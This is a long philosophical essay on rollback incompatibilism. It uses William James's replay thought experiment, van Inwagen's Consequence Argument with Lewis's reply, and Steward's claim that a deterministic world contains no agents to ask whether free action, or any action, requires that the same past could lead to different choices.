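# Rollback incompatibilism: does agency require that the same past could lead to different actions?

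## What does it mean to say the same past could have led to a different action?

Rollback incompatibilism is the view that a being acts freely only if a different action could have followed from exactly the same state of the world. Some of its defenders think every action requires this, whether free or unfree. The name refers to a thought experiment in which the whole world, including the agent, returns to an earlier state and events run again from there.

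The American philosopher William James put the thought experiment to Harvard divinity students in "The Dilemma of Determinism", a lecture that he published in September 1884 and later reprinted in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*. He could walk home by Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. He asked the students to suppose that he takes Divinity Avenue, and that the powers in charge of the universe then erase ten minutes and everything in them, returning him to the door of the hall just as he was before choosing. With everything else unchanged, he now takes Oxford Street.

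James knew that nobody could run this experiment, but he meant it to make a disagreement exact. The two histories are identical up to the door and differ only afterwards, and a determinist must say that one of them was never possible. James thought no spectator could tell which, because either walk, once he had taken it, would seem to follow just as naturally from what came before. Listeners therefore had no reason to expect an undetermined choice to look like a fit of madness.

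This is a problem for James's own side too, as he admitted. If both walks fit the past equally well, then watching him go down Divinity Avenue cannot show that he might have gone the other way. He concluded that outward evidence can never decide the matter, and that people become determinists or indeterminists depending on which sort of world seems more rational to them. That conclusion was too strong. Physicists developed quantum mechanics some forty years later, and as Derk Pereboom explains in *Free Will* (2022), its realist interpretations include deterministic and indeterministic ones. The question is still open, but it now depends on physics as well as temperament.

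### Determinism and indeterminism

A small table can represent James's choice between the two streets. Let a *state* be the complete condition of the world at a moment, including every particle and every thought in James's head. For each state, the table lists what the laws of nature allow to come next. S is the actual state when James is at the door. S* is very similar, except that James has a strong wish to see Oxford Street.

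| State at the door | What can follow if determinism is true | What can follow in one sort of indeterministic world |
|---|---|---|
| S (James as he was) | Divinity Avenue | Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street |
| S* (James wants to see Oxford Street) | Oxford Street | Oxford Street |

*Determinism* is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, every row in a complete table of this kind has exactly one entry. *Indeterminism* is the denial of determinism, so it is true if even one row has more than one entry. James compared the deterministic universe to an iron block, and described the indeterministic universe as one whose parts have some "loose play" on one another, so that two futures can both be really possible until one of them happens.

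Indeterminism is therefore a weak claim. A world could be indeterministic only because a single radioactive atom might or might not have decayed one afternoon, while the laws fixed everything that any person ever did. No replay of that world would show a person choosing differently. Someone who thinks that free action needs open alternatives needs indeterminism at particular moments, when people are deciding what to do.

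The table simplifies in two ways. First, time may have no "next" moment, so a careful definition compares pairs of times. *A New Role for Rollbacks*, a recent paper on replay arguments, defines the world as indeterministic if, for some earlier and some later time, the complete earlier state and the laws are compatible with more than one later state. Second, the table leaves out probabilities. Oxford Street might have had an even chance, a one-in-a-million chance, or no definite probability at all, a possibility some libertarians take seriously. Pereboom points out that if every action were 99.9 percent probable given its causes, our actions would be undetermined, but our situation would hardly differ in practice from a deterministic one. Rollback incompatibilism in its bare form requires only that *some* replay could end in a different action. A tiny chance meets that requirement, but this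 leaves open whether such a chance could matter to anyone's freedom.

The table also shows that if anyone could run replays from S, two runs that ended on different streets would refute determinism. Ten thousand runs that all ended on Divinity Avenue would not establish determinism, because Oxford Street might have been possible but very unlikely.

### The positions

*Compatibilism* is the view that we could have free will even if determinism were true, and *incompatibilism* is the view that we could not. Neither view implies that determinism is true or false. An incompatibilist who believes that we have free will is a *libertarian* (in a sense unrelated to politics) and must conclude that determinism is false. An incompatibilist who accepts determinism and therefore denies free will is a *hard determinist*. Few people are now pure hard determinists, because few are sure that the universe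 is deterministic. Most present-day sceptics about free will, including Pereboom, think that we probably or certainly lack it whether or not determinism is true.

All of this depends on what "free will" means, and Pereboom separates four senses. It can mean the ability, at a given time, either to act or to refrain; the ability to act without causes beyond one's control determining one to do so; the ability to act on reasons, which almost everybody agrees human beings have; or whatever control a person needs in order to deserve praise or blame. Replays bear most directly on the ability to act or refrain. A person may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, Pereboom thinks it may be possible to construct cases in which nothing determines what an agent does and yet the agent could not have refrained.

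The terms "hard" and "soft" determinism come from James's lecture, and he meant the second as an insult. He complained that soft determinists keep the pleasant word "freedom" by redefining it, for example as acting without external constraint or acting rightly. He said that in those senses we are plainly free sometimes and unfree at other times, so there is no problem left to discuss. He called this "a quagmire of evasion" and proposed to drop the word "freedom" and argue about possibilities instead. Compatibilists can fairly reply that whether someone had a gun to his head matters to how we should treat him, and may be what people have in mind when they ask whether he acted freely. But James was right that this is a different question from whether a replay could turn out differently.

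### Two readings of "could have done otherwise"

Much of the dispute is about what "could have done differently" means. Relativist (2018) gives two readings in *Moral accountability under Compatibilism*, the opening post of a discussion on an internet philosophy forum. The example is a drunk driver who hits a cyclist and drives away. Relativist says she could have done differently if she had firmly believed that the risk outweighed her impulse to drive, but that something in her past would have had to be different for her to believe this. Relativist then asks whether there is a possible world with a history identical to ours in which a person has exactly the same beliefs, desires and impulses at the moment of choice but chooses the other option.

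The driver's case illustrates the *conditional reading* of "could have done otherwise", on which she would have done otherwise had she wanted or judged differently. The identical-history case illustrates the *all-the-same reading*, on which she could have done otherwise with everything just as it was. In the table, the conditional reading compares two rows. James goes down Divinity Avenue from S and down Oxford Street from S*, so it is true in the deterministic column that he would have taken Oxford Street if he had wanted to. The all-the-same reading is true only if the row for S has a second entry.

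A replay tests only the all-the-same reading, because it returns the world to S, with James's wants and judgements as they were, and never to S*. No replay could show whether James would have acted on a different wish if he had had one. Compatibilists who rely on the conditional reading can therefore concede that every replay would end on Divinity Avenue and still consistently hold that James could have gone the other way.

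Another poster in the same discussion, Terrapin Station, thought this worthless, objecting that one might as well say nuclear bombs could produce flowers if atoms behaved differently. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because it changes the laws of nature, whereas the driver's case changes only a belief of a kind that people do acquire, sometimes after a near miss. The conditional reading does capture the fact that her conduct depended on what she believed. But it doesn't show that she could have taken the better course that night with the beliefs she had, which is what incompatibilists want to know.

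Saying that everything is the same also requires saying up to what time. James's replay goes back ten minutes, to the moment before his choice, but some libertarians would put the important moment earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a proposal by Alfred Mele on which chance may affect which considerations come to mind while a person deliberates, and the person's judgement of what is best may then settle the decision. Suppose it is undetermined whether James remembers, on his way to the door, that a friend lives on Oxford Street. A replay that starts before the memory might end on either street, but one that starts after he has made up his mind would always end the same way. Libertarians who insist on openness at the very moment of choice will say that the chance event in this example comes too early. So two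 people can agree that freedom requires varying replays and disagree about how far back to rewind.

### How strong is the requirement?

The all-the-same reading is much older than James. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit theologian, held that an agent is free if, with everything required for acting in place, the agent can act and can also not act. This formula leaves room for dispute over what "everything required" includes. If it covers only things like working legs and an unlocked door, a compatibilist can accept the formula. The formula becomes a replay condition if the requirements cover the whole prior state of the world, including the agent's motives.

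Robert Kane, an influential recent libertarian, closed that gap by requiring that the agent be able both to act and to act otherwise given the same past circumstances and laws of nature. In the table, this means the row for S must have a second entry.

The requirement comes in two strengths:

- *About free action:* an agent acts freely only if some replay from the same past could end in a different action.
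- *About any action:* an agent acts at all only if some replay from the same past could end in a different action.

If determinism is true, the weaker claim implies that people still do things, such as walking home or signing contracts, but never freely. The stronger claim implies that there are no actions, only bodily movements, some of them very complicated. Kane's condition belongs with the weaker claim, while Helen Steward defends a version of the stronger one, which she calls agency incompatibilism and extends to animals.

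Both claims state a necessary condition, but not a sufficient one. A radioactive atom meets the replay condition, since the same atom may decay in one run and not in another, but nobody thinks it chooses. The condition also doesn't imply that anything might happen. James lost patience with critics who said that if the will were free, a mother would be as likely to strangle her first child as to nurse it. He answered that the claim concerns only alternatives that really tempt the person.

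Most defenders of rollback incompatibilism do not require that every free action could vary across replays. *A New Role for Rollbacks* describes a man who freely shapes his own helpful character, which later determines him to rescue a wounded animal. Every replay from just before the rescue would end the same way. The rescue can still count as free because its freedom comes from the earlier choices that formed his character, and replays of those choices must be able to vary. Kane similarly requires indeterminism at the moments of inner conflict in which people form their characters, but allows that a settled character may determine much of what they do afterwards.

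### Where the name comes from

"Rollback incompatibilism" is not an established label. Pierre-Normand, a poster in the 2018 forum discussion about the drunk driver, coined a similar term, "rollback libertarianism". Pierre-Normand believes that free agents have alternative possibilities, but rejects the view that they could act differently given exactly the same past. He or she attributed that view to many libertarians, and to Kane "with some caveats", and objected that a power to choose differently with all one's reasons unchanged would make rational action unintelligible.

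This position is unusual, and Pierre-Normand had to defend it again in 2025, when flannel jesus disputed whether it was libertarianism at all. Pierre-Normand granted that if the clock went back, exactly the same things would happen, but denied that this fixes what an agent does when we describe it as an action done for reasons. flannel jesus answered that determinism just means "same input, same output", so anyone who expects identical replays has accepted determinism and is a compatibilist about free will. On the definition of determinism given above, flannel jesus is right about the replays. But that definition leaves open the serious question of whether an agent might still have real alternatives when we describe the situation in terms of reasons and abilities and leave out the physical detail.

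The academic literature uses other names, including *libertarianism* for the view that we have a free will that determinism would exclude, and *leeway incompatibilism* for the view that determinism threatens free will because it removes alternatives. Philosophers usually contrast leeway incompatibilism with views on which the problem is that a determined agent is not the true source of what it does. Many writers use the image of replaying the past. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in a passage quoted in *Agency and Neuroscience*, defines free will by asking whether your choice could have been different if someone "could rerun the tape of your life", and then says the laws of physics rule it out. But the phrase *rollback argument* usually names an argument against libertarians. In Peter van Inwagen's version, the best known, God returns the world a thousand times to the moment before a woman called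 Alice either lies or tells the truth.

So some people have used the same thought experiment to argue that freedom needs varying replays, and others to argue that varying replays would ruin it. One question is whether agency needs the variation, that is, whether someone who would do the same thing in every replay lacks freedom or even fails to act. Another is whether the variation would help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even if determinism would exclude free will, "it is far from obvious how indeterminism would help". *I found an article that neatly describes my problem with libertarian free will* (flannel jesus, 2025) argues that if the whole world, including your will, went back to its earlier state and something different then happened, you could not credit the difference to your will.

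If freedom requires that the same past could lead to different actions, and this variation destroys control, then free will is impossible in any world. A libertarian can accept the weaker claim that variation does not by itself supply control, but must then explain what else does.

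## If the past and the laws are fixed, does determinism leave an agent only one option?

The best-known case for answering yes is the *Consequence Argument*. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws. So what follows from them, including what we are doing now, is not up to us either. Van Inwagen named the argument and gave three formal versions of it in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Its modern form goes back to Carl Ginet, who published a version in 1966. In *Incompatibilism and the Fixity of the Past*, Tognazzini and Fischer trace the pattern of reasoning to the early Christian theologian Origen. Ancient and medieval writers reasoned from earlier truths about what people would do, or from God's earlier beliefs about it, rather than from physical causes.

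Van Inwagen uses "free will" to mean only the ability to act or to refrain. In *Metaphysics* (2009) he compares someone who has it to a traveller at a fork in the road who can take more than one branch. Whether anyone needs this ability to deserve blame is a separate question, and Harry Frankfurt's famous examples have made it hard to answer.

### From abilities to possible worlds

Determinism is a claim about states and laws, while free will concerns what people are able to do, so an argument from one to the other has to connect them. In *Ginet's Principle* (2025), van Inwagen does this with *possible worlds*. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is the way things are. He treats an agent's ability to do something as *access to a world* in which she does it. If Sally is able to be in Chicago by noon tomorrow, she has access to a world in which she is there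 at noon tomorrow.

In these terms, a world is deterministic if no other world has both the same laws and even one momentary state in common with it. The argument then needs two assumptions:

- *Same laws:* any world to which anyone has access has the actual laws of nature.
- *Shared state:* any world to which anyone has access shares at least one momentary state with the actual world.

Suppose Sally has access to some world. By the two assumptions, that world has the actual laws and shares a state with the actual world. If determinism is true, only the actual world meets both conditions. So Sally, like everyone else, has access only to the actual world, and nobody is able to do anything except what they actually do.

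Van Inwagen thinks this version fails because our abilities are not precise enough to pick out a single world. If he can raise his left arm, there are countless worlds in which he raises it, differing in the exact angle of the arm or in the weather on some distant planet, and nothing he can do would settle which of them was actual. It is therefore implausible that anyone has access to any particular non-actual world, however free we are, so we could not conclude anything about freedom from an argument that determinism rules out such access.

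He fixes this by defining access to groups of worlds. An agent has access to a group of worlds if she is able to do something such that, if she did it, one of those worlds would be actual. In this sense, Sally may have access to the worlds in which she owns a Shiba Inu, though no act of hers would select a particular one.

Access to a group of worlds differs from access to a single world, because an agent can have access to a group without having access to every smaller group inside it. Van Inwagen shows this with a dartboard. Suppose he can throw a dart so that it would hit the board, but none of the throws he can make *would* hit the bull's-eye, although some *might*. He then has access to the worlds in which the dart hits the board, but not to the smaller group in which it hits the bull's-eye.

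Access does carry over to larger groups. If an agent can raise his arm, he also has access to the worlds in which either he raises his arm or protons have a different mass relative to electrons. Some of those worlds have different laws, so the assumption that every world in an accessible group has the actual laws is false. Van Inwagen therefore defines a *might-world* as a world that might be actual if somebody did something they are able to do. A world in which the agent's dart hits the bull's-eye can be a might-world, and a world with strange protons presumably is not. Van Inwagen then restricts both assumptions to might-worlds and adds the "Might" Requirement: if someone has access to a group of worlds, at least one of them is a might-world. This is hard to deny, since whichever world became actual when the agent acted would be one that might have become actual.

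The new deduction runs as follows, with G standing for any group of worlds.

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some agent has access to G | Supposition |
| 2 | At least one world in G, call it z, is a might-world | Line 1 and the "Might" Requirement |
| 3 | z has the actual laws | Line 2 and the same-laws assumption |
| 4 | z shares a momentary state with the actual world | Line 2 and the shared-state assumption |
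| 5 | z is the actual world | Lines 3 and 4, and determinism |
| 6 | The actual world is in G | Lines 2 and 5 |

So if determinism is true, every group of worlds to which anyone has access includes the actual world. In van Inwagen's example, a woman must answer a very important question with "Yes" or "No". If she has free will, she has access both to the worlds in which she says "Yes" and to the worlds in which she says "No". No world belongs to both groups, so if she in fact says "Yes", the actual world is not one of the "No" worlds. By line 6, she therefore had no access to the "No" worlds, which means she was not able to say "No".

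Since the steps are valid, a compatibilist has to reject a premise, and the two assumptions are the obvious targets. Van Inwagen treats the "Might" Requirement as a conceptual truth but admits that the assumptions are substantial metaphysical claims. He also argues that each assumption is necessarily true if it is true at all, because it describes a relation between worlds that does not depend on which world is actual. The incompatibilist needs the assumptions to be necessary because incompatibilism is a claim about every possible deterministic world, not only ours.

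### The case for the fixed past

The idea behind the shared-state assumption is, in Ginet's words, that "our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past." Van Inwagen turns this into the principle that every might-world has the same past as the actual world. This principle of the fixed past is stronger than the argument requires, because worlds with the same past share many momentary states and the deduction needs only one shared state.

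To show what denying the principle would mean, van Inwagen imagines Ingrid, who denies it. She gives the actual past a proper name, "Clio", so that she can always refer to this past, since the phrase "the actual past" would refer to whatever past she ended up having. Ingrid must then accept that she is able to do something such that, if she did it, she might be in a position to say truly, "Clio is not the actual past." Van Inwagen thinks nobody could have such an ability, but he adds that people who disagree with him are not denying the obvious.

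That modesty is appropriate, because the example shows how implausible it seems to deny that the past is fixed, but not that the denial is false. An opponent can reply that if Ingrid had acted differently, she would not have replaced Clio with something else. A different past would have led up to her action all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) adds a rival explanation of why the past seems fixed. Our choices cause only later events, which is enough to explain why it is pointless to deliberate about yesterday. On this explanation we lack causal power over the past, but it does not follow that every alternative open to us must have exactly the past we have had.

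The philosopher Wes Holliday tried to break this deadlock in 2012 with a direct argument for the fixed past. Tognazzini and Fischer discuss his example, in which the Athenian commander Themistocles is causally determined not to send his fleet to Corinth. An action is *inconsistent with the past* if the past would have had to be different for the agent to do it. No possible world contains an action that is inconsistent with that world's past. Holliday adds that if nobody in any possible world performs a certain type of action, then nobody can perform that type of action. Therefore Themistocles cannot send the fleet to Corinth.

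Tognazzini and Fischer reply that sending the fleet to Corinth is not itself impossible. Themistocles does it in many possible worlds, and in those worlds it is consistent with the past. It belongs to the impossible type only as things actually stand. A compatibilist will accept that being able to do something requires a possible world in which the agent does it, but will see no reason why the action must also be inconsistent with the past of *that* world. This seems right, and Holliday's premise, as they state it, would apparently prove too much. Nobody in any world performs an action of the type "action that the agent never performs", so the premise would imply that nobody, determined or not, is able to do anything he does not do.

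### Lewis: a law would have been broken

David Lewis, in his 1981 paper "Are We Free to Break the Laws?", gave the reply that most later compatibilists start from. He imagined that determinism is true and that he kept his hand down during a vote at a department meeting, and asked whether he was able to raise it. If he had raised it, either the laws or the whole of the past would have been different. According to the Consequence Argument, he was therefore unable to raise it, since nobody can change the laws or the past.

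Lewis answered that two claims are easy to confuse here. *Freedom and the Open Future*, a paper defending incompatibilism, sets them side by side. In substance they are:

- *Weak thesis:* there is something I can do, and if I did it, some law would have been broken.
- *Strong thesis:* I can break a law by what I do.

Lewis accepted the weak thesis and rejected the strong one. According to his theory of counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if something else had), if he had raised his hand, the past would have been exactly the same until shortly before his decision. Then a tiny event that the actual laws do not allow would have occurred, perhaps the firing of a few neurons that did not actually fire, and everything afterward, including the raised hand, would have followed lawfully. Lewis called such an event a divergence miracle, although it is a miracle only by the standard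 of our laws. Because it would have come before he raised his hand and helped cause him to raise it, raising his hand would not have caused any law to be broken. By contrast, making a stone travel faster than light would itself break a law.

Lewis denies the same-laws assumption in van Inwagen's deduction and keeps the shared-state assumption. He must still give up the full principle of the fixed past, because the moments between the miracle and the raised hand would have been slightly different. But van Inwagen's formal argument relies on only one shared state, so saying that the recent past is a little flexible would not help Lewis.

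Van Inwagen replies that even the weak thesis attributes miraculous powers to ordinary people. Suppose that at 5:00 p.m. the past and the laws already guarantee that Tim will drink a third martini at 7:07. The next day Sophie, who accepts determinism and also believes in free will, tells him that he could have stopped at two. Van Inwagen says she is crediting Tim with the power to prevent something that was already causally determined, which is what he means by a power to work miracles. On his view, this power is miraculous even though stopping at two martinis breaks no law in itself. Similarly, if he said during a talk in another country that he was able to be in Jerusalem in thirty seconds, he would be claiming a miraculous power, although being in Jerusalem breaks no law.

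For readers who dislike the word "miracle", van Inwagen says instead that Tim has an ability he will not exercise unless something happens first that is, as things stand, causally impossible. Van Inwagen illustrates how odd this is with a promise. Suppose you believe that you are determined to say "Yes" next week, and a friend whose life depends on your answer begs you to promise to say "No". You refuse, because you won't say "No" unless something causally impossible happens. Your friend replies that, according to the philosophy you both share, you may well be *able* to say "No". Van Inwagen is not sure how you should explain your refusal.

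There seems to be an answer, since a sincere promise requires more than ability. Someone who is certain that she will go on smoking cannot honestly promise to stop, even if she is able to. *How (Not) To Think About the Sense of 'Able'* (2021) makes a related objection, that van Inwagen asks too much when he says free will requires the sort of ability we need to make a promise. Still, the example shows how strange it is for an agent to be certain that she will not do something and also treat it as one of her options.

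Van Inwagen does not claim to have refuted Lewis. He also rejects an argument on his own side by his former teacher Richard Taylor, who would say to people claiming such abilities, "let's see you do it." Nobody can obey a command to prevent something that is determined to happen, but nobody can obey a command to do something they are not going to do either, and this does not show that we are able to do only what we actually do. Van Inwagen advises the compatibilist to admit the consequence and argue that it is harmless. The miracles would be tiny, and they will never occur, since if something determines Tim to have three martinis, it also determines that he will not use his ability to stop at two. But van Inwagen rejects the old accusation that libertarians believe in freedom from causal law. He replies that libertarians think everything we do is consistent with the past and the laws, while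 a determinist who believes in free will has to say we have these odd abilities.

A reviewer of van Inwagen's collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Lewis wins outright, and gives an everyday case in his support. Alice muses about pressing a button, has no desire to press it, and doesn't. She was surely able to press it, but if she had, she would have wanted to just beforehand, so the recent past would have been slightly different. Such abilities are therefore ordinary, and nobody thinks Alice could have changed the past. According to the reviewer, van Inwagen would have to say Alice was not able to press the button, since he holds that we are rarely able to do otherwise.

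The case is good evidence that ordinary talk of ability allows the last few moments to vary, but weaker evidence for Lewis's conclusion. A libertarian can say that a minute earlier it was undetermined whether Alice would come to want to press the button, so both continuations had the same past up to then. In a deterministic world there is no such earlier moment, so a law would have to be broken instead. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against van Inwagen's charge about miracles, but argues that Lewis's view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that we can perform miracles. Lewis thought of laws as regularities that belong to the best overall summary of what happens, and the worry is presumably that this gives him no reason why the exception to a law could never be the act itself. Beebee thinks he needs a broadly conditional account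 of ability to rule this out.

### A different past

A compatibilist can instead keep the laws fixed and give up the shared-state assumption. If determinism is true, a different action under the same laws requires a different state at every earlier time, back to the Big Bang. The differences could be invisible, although changing the whole past sounds worse than allowing a tiny miracle. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes a version of this view in which microscopic facts about the past determine the future, but only large-scale facts about the past are beyond our power to alter. Had Tim stopped at two martinis, some particles in the early universe would have been in very slightly different positions, but the dinosaurs would still have died out.

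Barry Loewer, a philosopher of physics, defends a view of this kind. In *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus* (2020), he agrees with Lewis about roughly where the argument goes wrong but rejects Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. *Strong Determinism* (2022) reports that Loewer allows us influence over the universe's past, though only at the microscopic level, and none over the laws. The same paper points out that if the laws permit only one history of the universe, which it calls strong determinism, then no other past is lawful, and influence over the past would also be influence over the laws. So Loewer's defence works only if the laws leave the starting state open.

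The drawback is that something about the distant past would have been different if we had acted differently, as Ingrid ended up saying about Clio. A compatibilist will say, as Lewis does about laws, that this is not causal power over the past. But it can be hard to say how much of the past may vary in this way. The legal philosopher Michael Moore accepts that agents in some possible cases have control over the past, and tries to limit it. Swenson argues in *Compatibilism and Control over the Past* that Moore fails and that compatibilists in general face the same challenge.

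### Does powerlessness transfer?

Much of the literature concerns another version of the Consequence Argument, which van Inwagen also published in 1983. It uses an operator N, where "N p" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. By *rule alpha*, if p is logically necessary, then N p. By *rule beta*, if N p and N (if p then q), then N q. So if you have no choice about one thing, and no choice about whether it leads to another, you have no choice about the second thing either.

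Let H be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any people, L the laws of nature, and P any truth, such as that Tim has a third martini. If determinism is true, then necessarily, if H and L are both true, so is P. It follows that necessarily, if H is true, then if L is true, so is P. By rule alpha, nobody has a choice about that conditional. Nobody has a choice about H, so by rule beta nobody has a choice about whether, if L is true, so is P. Nobody has a choice about L, so by rule beta again, nobody has a choice about P.

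In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that rule beta is invalid. Alpha and beta together imply that if you have no choice about p and no choice about q, you have no choice about both being true. If you could have tossed a fair coin but didn't, you had no choice about its not landing heads, because you cannot make a coin land heads. For the same reason, you had no choice about its not landing tails. But you did have a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, since you could have tossed it.

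Van Inwagen accepted the point and changed the operator. On the new definition, a truth is *untouchable* if nobody is or ever has been able to do anything such that, if they did it, the truth *might* be false. If you had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so "the coin does not land heads" was not untouchable and the counterexample fails. Van Inwagen was less confident about the new rule than he had been about the old one, because he had already been wrong once.

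Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, shows that the worry was unfounded. Calling p "untouchable" is equivalent to saying that p is true and would still be true whatever anyone did, out of all the things they are able to do. Suppose that p and "if p then q" are both untouchable. Take any person and anything she is able to do. If she did it, p and "if p then q" would both still be true. By a standard rule of the logic of counterfactuals, which comes from Lewis, the argument's most famous critic, anything that follows from what would be true would also be true, so q would still be true. Since this holds for every person and every available act, and q is in fact true, q is untouchable. Some logicians doubt the rule for impossible suppositions, but Hausmann applies it only to acts that somebody is able to perform, and these are possible.

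The proof also supports a shorter version of the argument, whose single premise is that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together. Critics worried that this premise might be stronger than the two separate premises. Hausmann's result implies that it follows from them.

The proof takes as premises that nobody has a choice about the past or the laws, and Hausmann leaves open whether these premises are true. The repair makes them easier to dispute. Almost everyone agrees that nobody has a choice about the laws of nature in the everyday sense of "choice". In the new sense, the premise is that nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the laws might have been different, and Lewis denies this. *Freedom and the Open Future* describes how compatibilists reply to two definitions of having a choice about something. If it means being able to *cause* that thing to be different,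 they accept that we have no choice about the past or the laws, but say that the transfer rule is invalid. If it means being able to act in such a way that the thing *would* be different, the rule is valid but they reject the premise.

### What "able" means

Some compatibilists go further and define ability so that determinism does not rule it out. The simplest *conditional account* turns the conditional reading of "could have done otherwise" into a definition. On this account, Tim was able to stop at two martinis because he would have stopped had he wanted to, or had he tried. Nobody would succeed in changing the past or the laws by trying, so the original premises are true under this definition while the conclusion is false, and rule beta fails. Incompatibilists answered that they were more confident of rule beta than of any such definition. This was reasonable when compatibilists themselves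 disagreed about the definition, but it would be a poor answer now if it relied on the original rule.

The simple conditional account has a well-known defect. A man may fear blood so much that he cannot bring himself to want to touch it. He would touch it if he wanted to, so the account implies that he is able to touch it, which seems false.

*Dispositional accounts* try to avoid this by treating abilities as something like fragility, a real feature that an object has even when the feature isn't showing. Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, among others, have developed such accounts. Van Inwagen himself offers compatibilists a comparison. Suppose the past and the laws guarantee that a window pane will never break. The pane would still break if a brick hit it, and nobody finds this mysterious. On a dispositional account, Tim's ability to stop at two is like the pane's fragility. The man who fears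 blood can have the physical ability to touch it even though his fear interferes with using that ability.

But something can have a disposition without being able to show it. A glass packed in thick foam is still fragile, but it can't break while the foam is there. Incompatibilists think that in a deterministic world, the past and the laws similarly prevent Tim from using his ability to do otherwise. Compatibilists reject the comparison because the foam would protect the glass even if a brick hit it, while nothing would have stopped Tim if he had decided to go home. So the dispute again depends on whether "could have done otherwise" should have the conditional or the all-the-same reading.

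A compatibilist who adopts a conditional or dispositional account must still choose between the earlier replies. If Tim was able to stop at two, some world in which he stops might have been actual. If determinism is true, that world has either different laws or a different state at every moment, so one of van Inwagen's assumptions must be false. The account gives a reason to think that the assumption's falsity is harmless. Christian List offers another way to weaken the assumption about the past, by holding fixed only the facts that would appear in a description at the level of agents.

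### When must the paths divide?

If the Consequence Argument is sound, determinism leaves an agent only one option, and anyone with alternatives must live in a world where the same past can continue in at least two ways. If the woman who says "Yes" was able to say "No", then she says "No" in some world that has the actual laws and is in the same state as the actual world at some moment. That state can therefore lawfully lead to either answer, and some replay from it ends in "No". This is the weaker form of rollback incompatibilism, which concerns free action. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* notes that one could rephrase the argument for a world of chance, where the remote past fixes the probabilities of our choices, if not the choices themselves.

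In the formal argument, the shared state could occur at any time, even a century before the woman was born. Ginet's principle, however, requires the two worlds to have the same past up to the time at which she has the ability. Still, an agent may have an ability some time before using it. If Tim is able at 5:00 to stop at two martinis, the paths must divide after 5:00, but they could do so at 5:30, when he might or might not run into a friend who invites him to an early dinner, or at 7:06, when he looks at the tray. A libertarian who wants the division to come at the choice itself has to add that a free agent remains able to do either thing until the moment of choosing.

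## Does acting at all require the power to do otherwise?

In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, Steward (2012) holds that nothing in a deterministic world acts, a view called *agency incompatibilism*. Suppose that determinism is true and the Consequence Argument is sound, so that Tim could not have stopped at two martinis. It still seems natural to say that he ordered, lifted and drank the third. On Steward's view he would have done none of these things. His arm, for example, would have risen without his raising it.

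Incompatibilists usually argue that responsibility requires alternatives because it seems unfair to blame someone for what she could not avoid. Steward instead argues from agency that only an agent can be responsible for anything, so if a deterministic world contains no agents, it contains no responsibility either. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on a view about when blame is fair.

### Acting as settling

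When a woman stands up, she settles whether she will be standing at that moment. Steward built her main argument on this idea in a book, *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). It runs roughly as follows in a summary by Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, which she later called a very good one:

1. Whenever an agent acts, some matter is up to the agent at that time, such as whether, when or how it moves.
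2. A matter is up to an agent at a time only if the agent settles it then, by acting.
3. Nobody can settle at a time what something earlier has already settled.
4. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws have already settled everything that happens now.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody settles anything by acting, and therefore nobody acts.

Clarke also suggests a definition on which an action settles whether something happens if it meets two conditions. First, the action and the laws of nature together guarantee that the thing happens or guarantee that it doesn't. Second, nothing earlier, together with the laws, guaranteed either outcome. Under determinism, no action meets the second condition.

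In *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, Steward (2014) explains the appeal of this idea by comparing agents with a brick. When a thrown brick breaks a window, we trace the damage back through the brick to the throw. According to Steward, we do not ordinarily think of agents this way. Earlier events influence an agent, but the agent has to turn that influence into movement, and how she does so is at her discretion. If something else wholly caused her movement, that other thing would be its ultimate source, and her role would be like the brick's.

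She finds the same idea in our ordinary view of motives. However firmly a man has decided to get out of bed, he still has to get up, and he may not. This is good evidence that decisions don't guarantee actions, but weaker evidence that the whole state of the world leaves actions open. Perhaps the man who stays in bed was more tired than the man who gets up, and would be just as tired in a replay.

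### What Steward rejects

According to the *causal theory of action*, which Steward regards as the orthodox view, a bodily movement is an action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. On this view, Tim's arm movement is an action because he wanted a drink, believed that the glass held one, and moved as a result. Action in this sense is compatible with determinism, because even if each event makes the next inevitable, some of those events can still be desires and decisions.

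One problem with the theory is the phrase "in the right way". In a well-known example of Donald Davidson's, a climber wants to get rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could do so by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip fails. His belief and desire caused the movement they gave him reason to make, but he didn't let go on purpose, or do anything at all. Steward suspects that, in the end, we can say only that the right way is the one that makes the agent the source of the movement. If so, the theory fails to explain action without mentioning agents.

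She also thinks the theory makes action too intellectual. People pace about, scratch themselves and jiggle their feet, and it is hard to find a belief and a desire behind each of these movements. It is often more obvious that an animal is doing something than that it has beliefs. Finally, she objects that the theory assumes agency from the start by describing actions as *bodily* movements. A clock has moving parts but no body, and she thinks that regarding something as having a body already involves regarding it as an agent in control of that body. This objection seems the weakest, since a causal theorist could speak of the movements of an organism without saying that anyone owns a body.

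### Cats, addicts and burning houses

Steward doubts that anyone can define action in other terms, and instead describes how people classify things. From infancy, people treat some things as sources of their own motion, with a point of view, wants and perceptions, and bodies that they control. She calls this the *agency scheme*, and signs of it appear in infants at about three months. In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2009) cites developmental evidence that children acquire a basic concept of agency before full-blown concepts of states such as belief.

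We apply the scheme to cats almost as readily as to people, so her argument covers cats too. She counts this as an advantage, because a theory on which only humans escape a universal determinism looks like special pleading for our own species. A power to settle things could have evolved long before us. On her view, animals still lack moral responsibility because they lack the necessary understanding.

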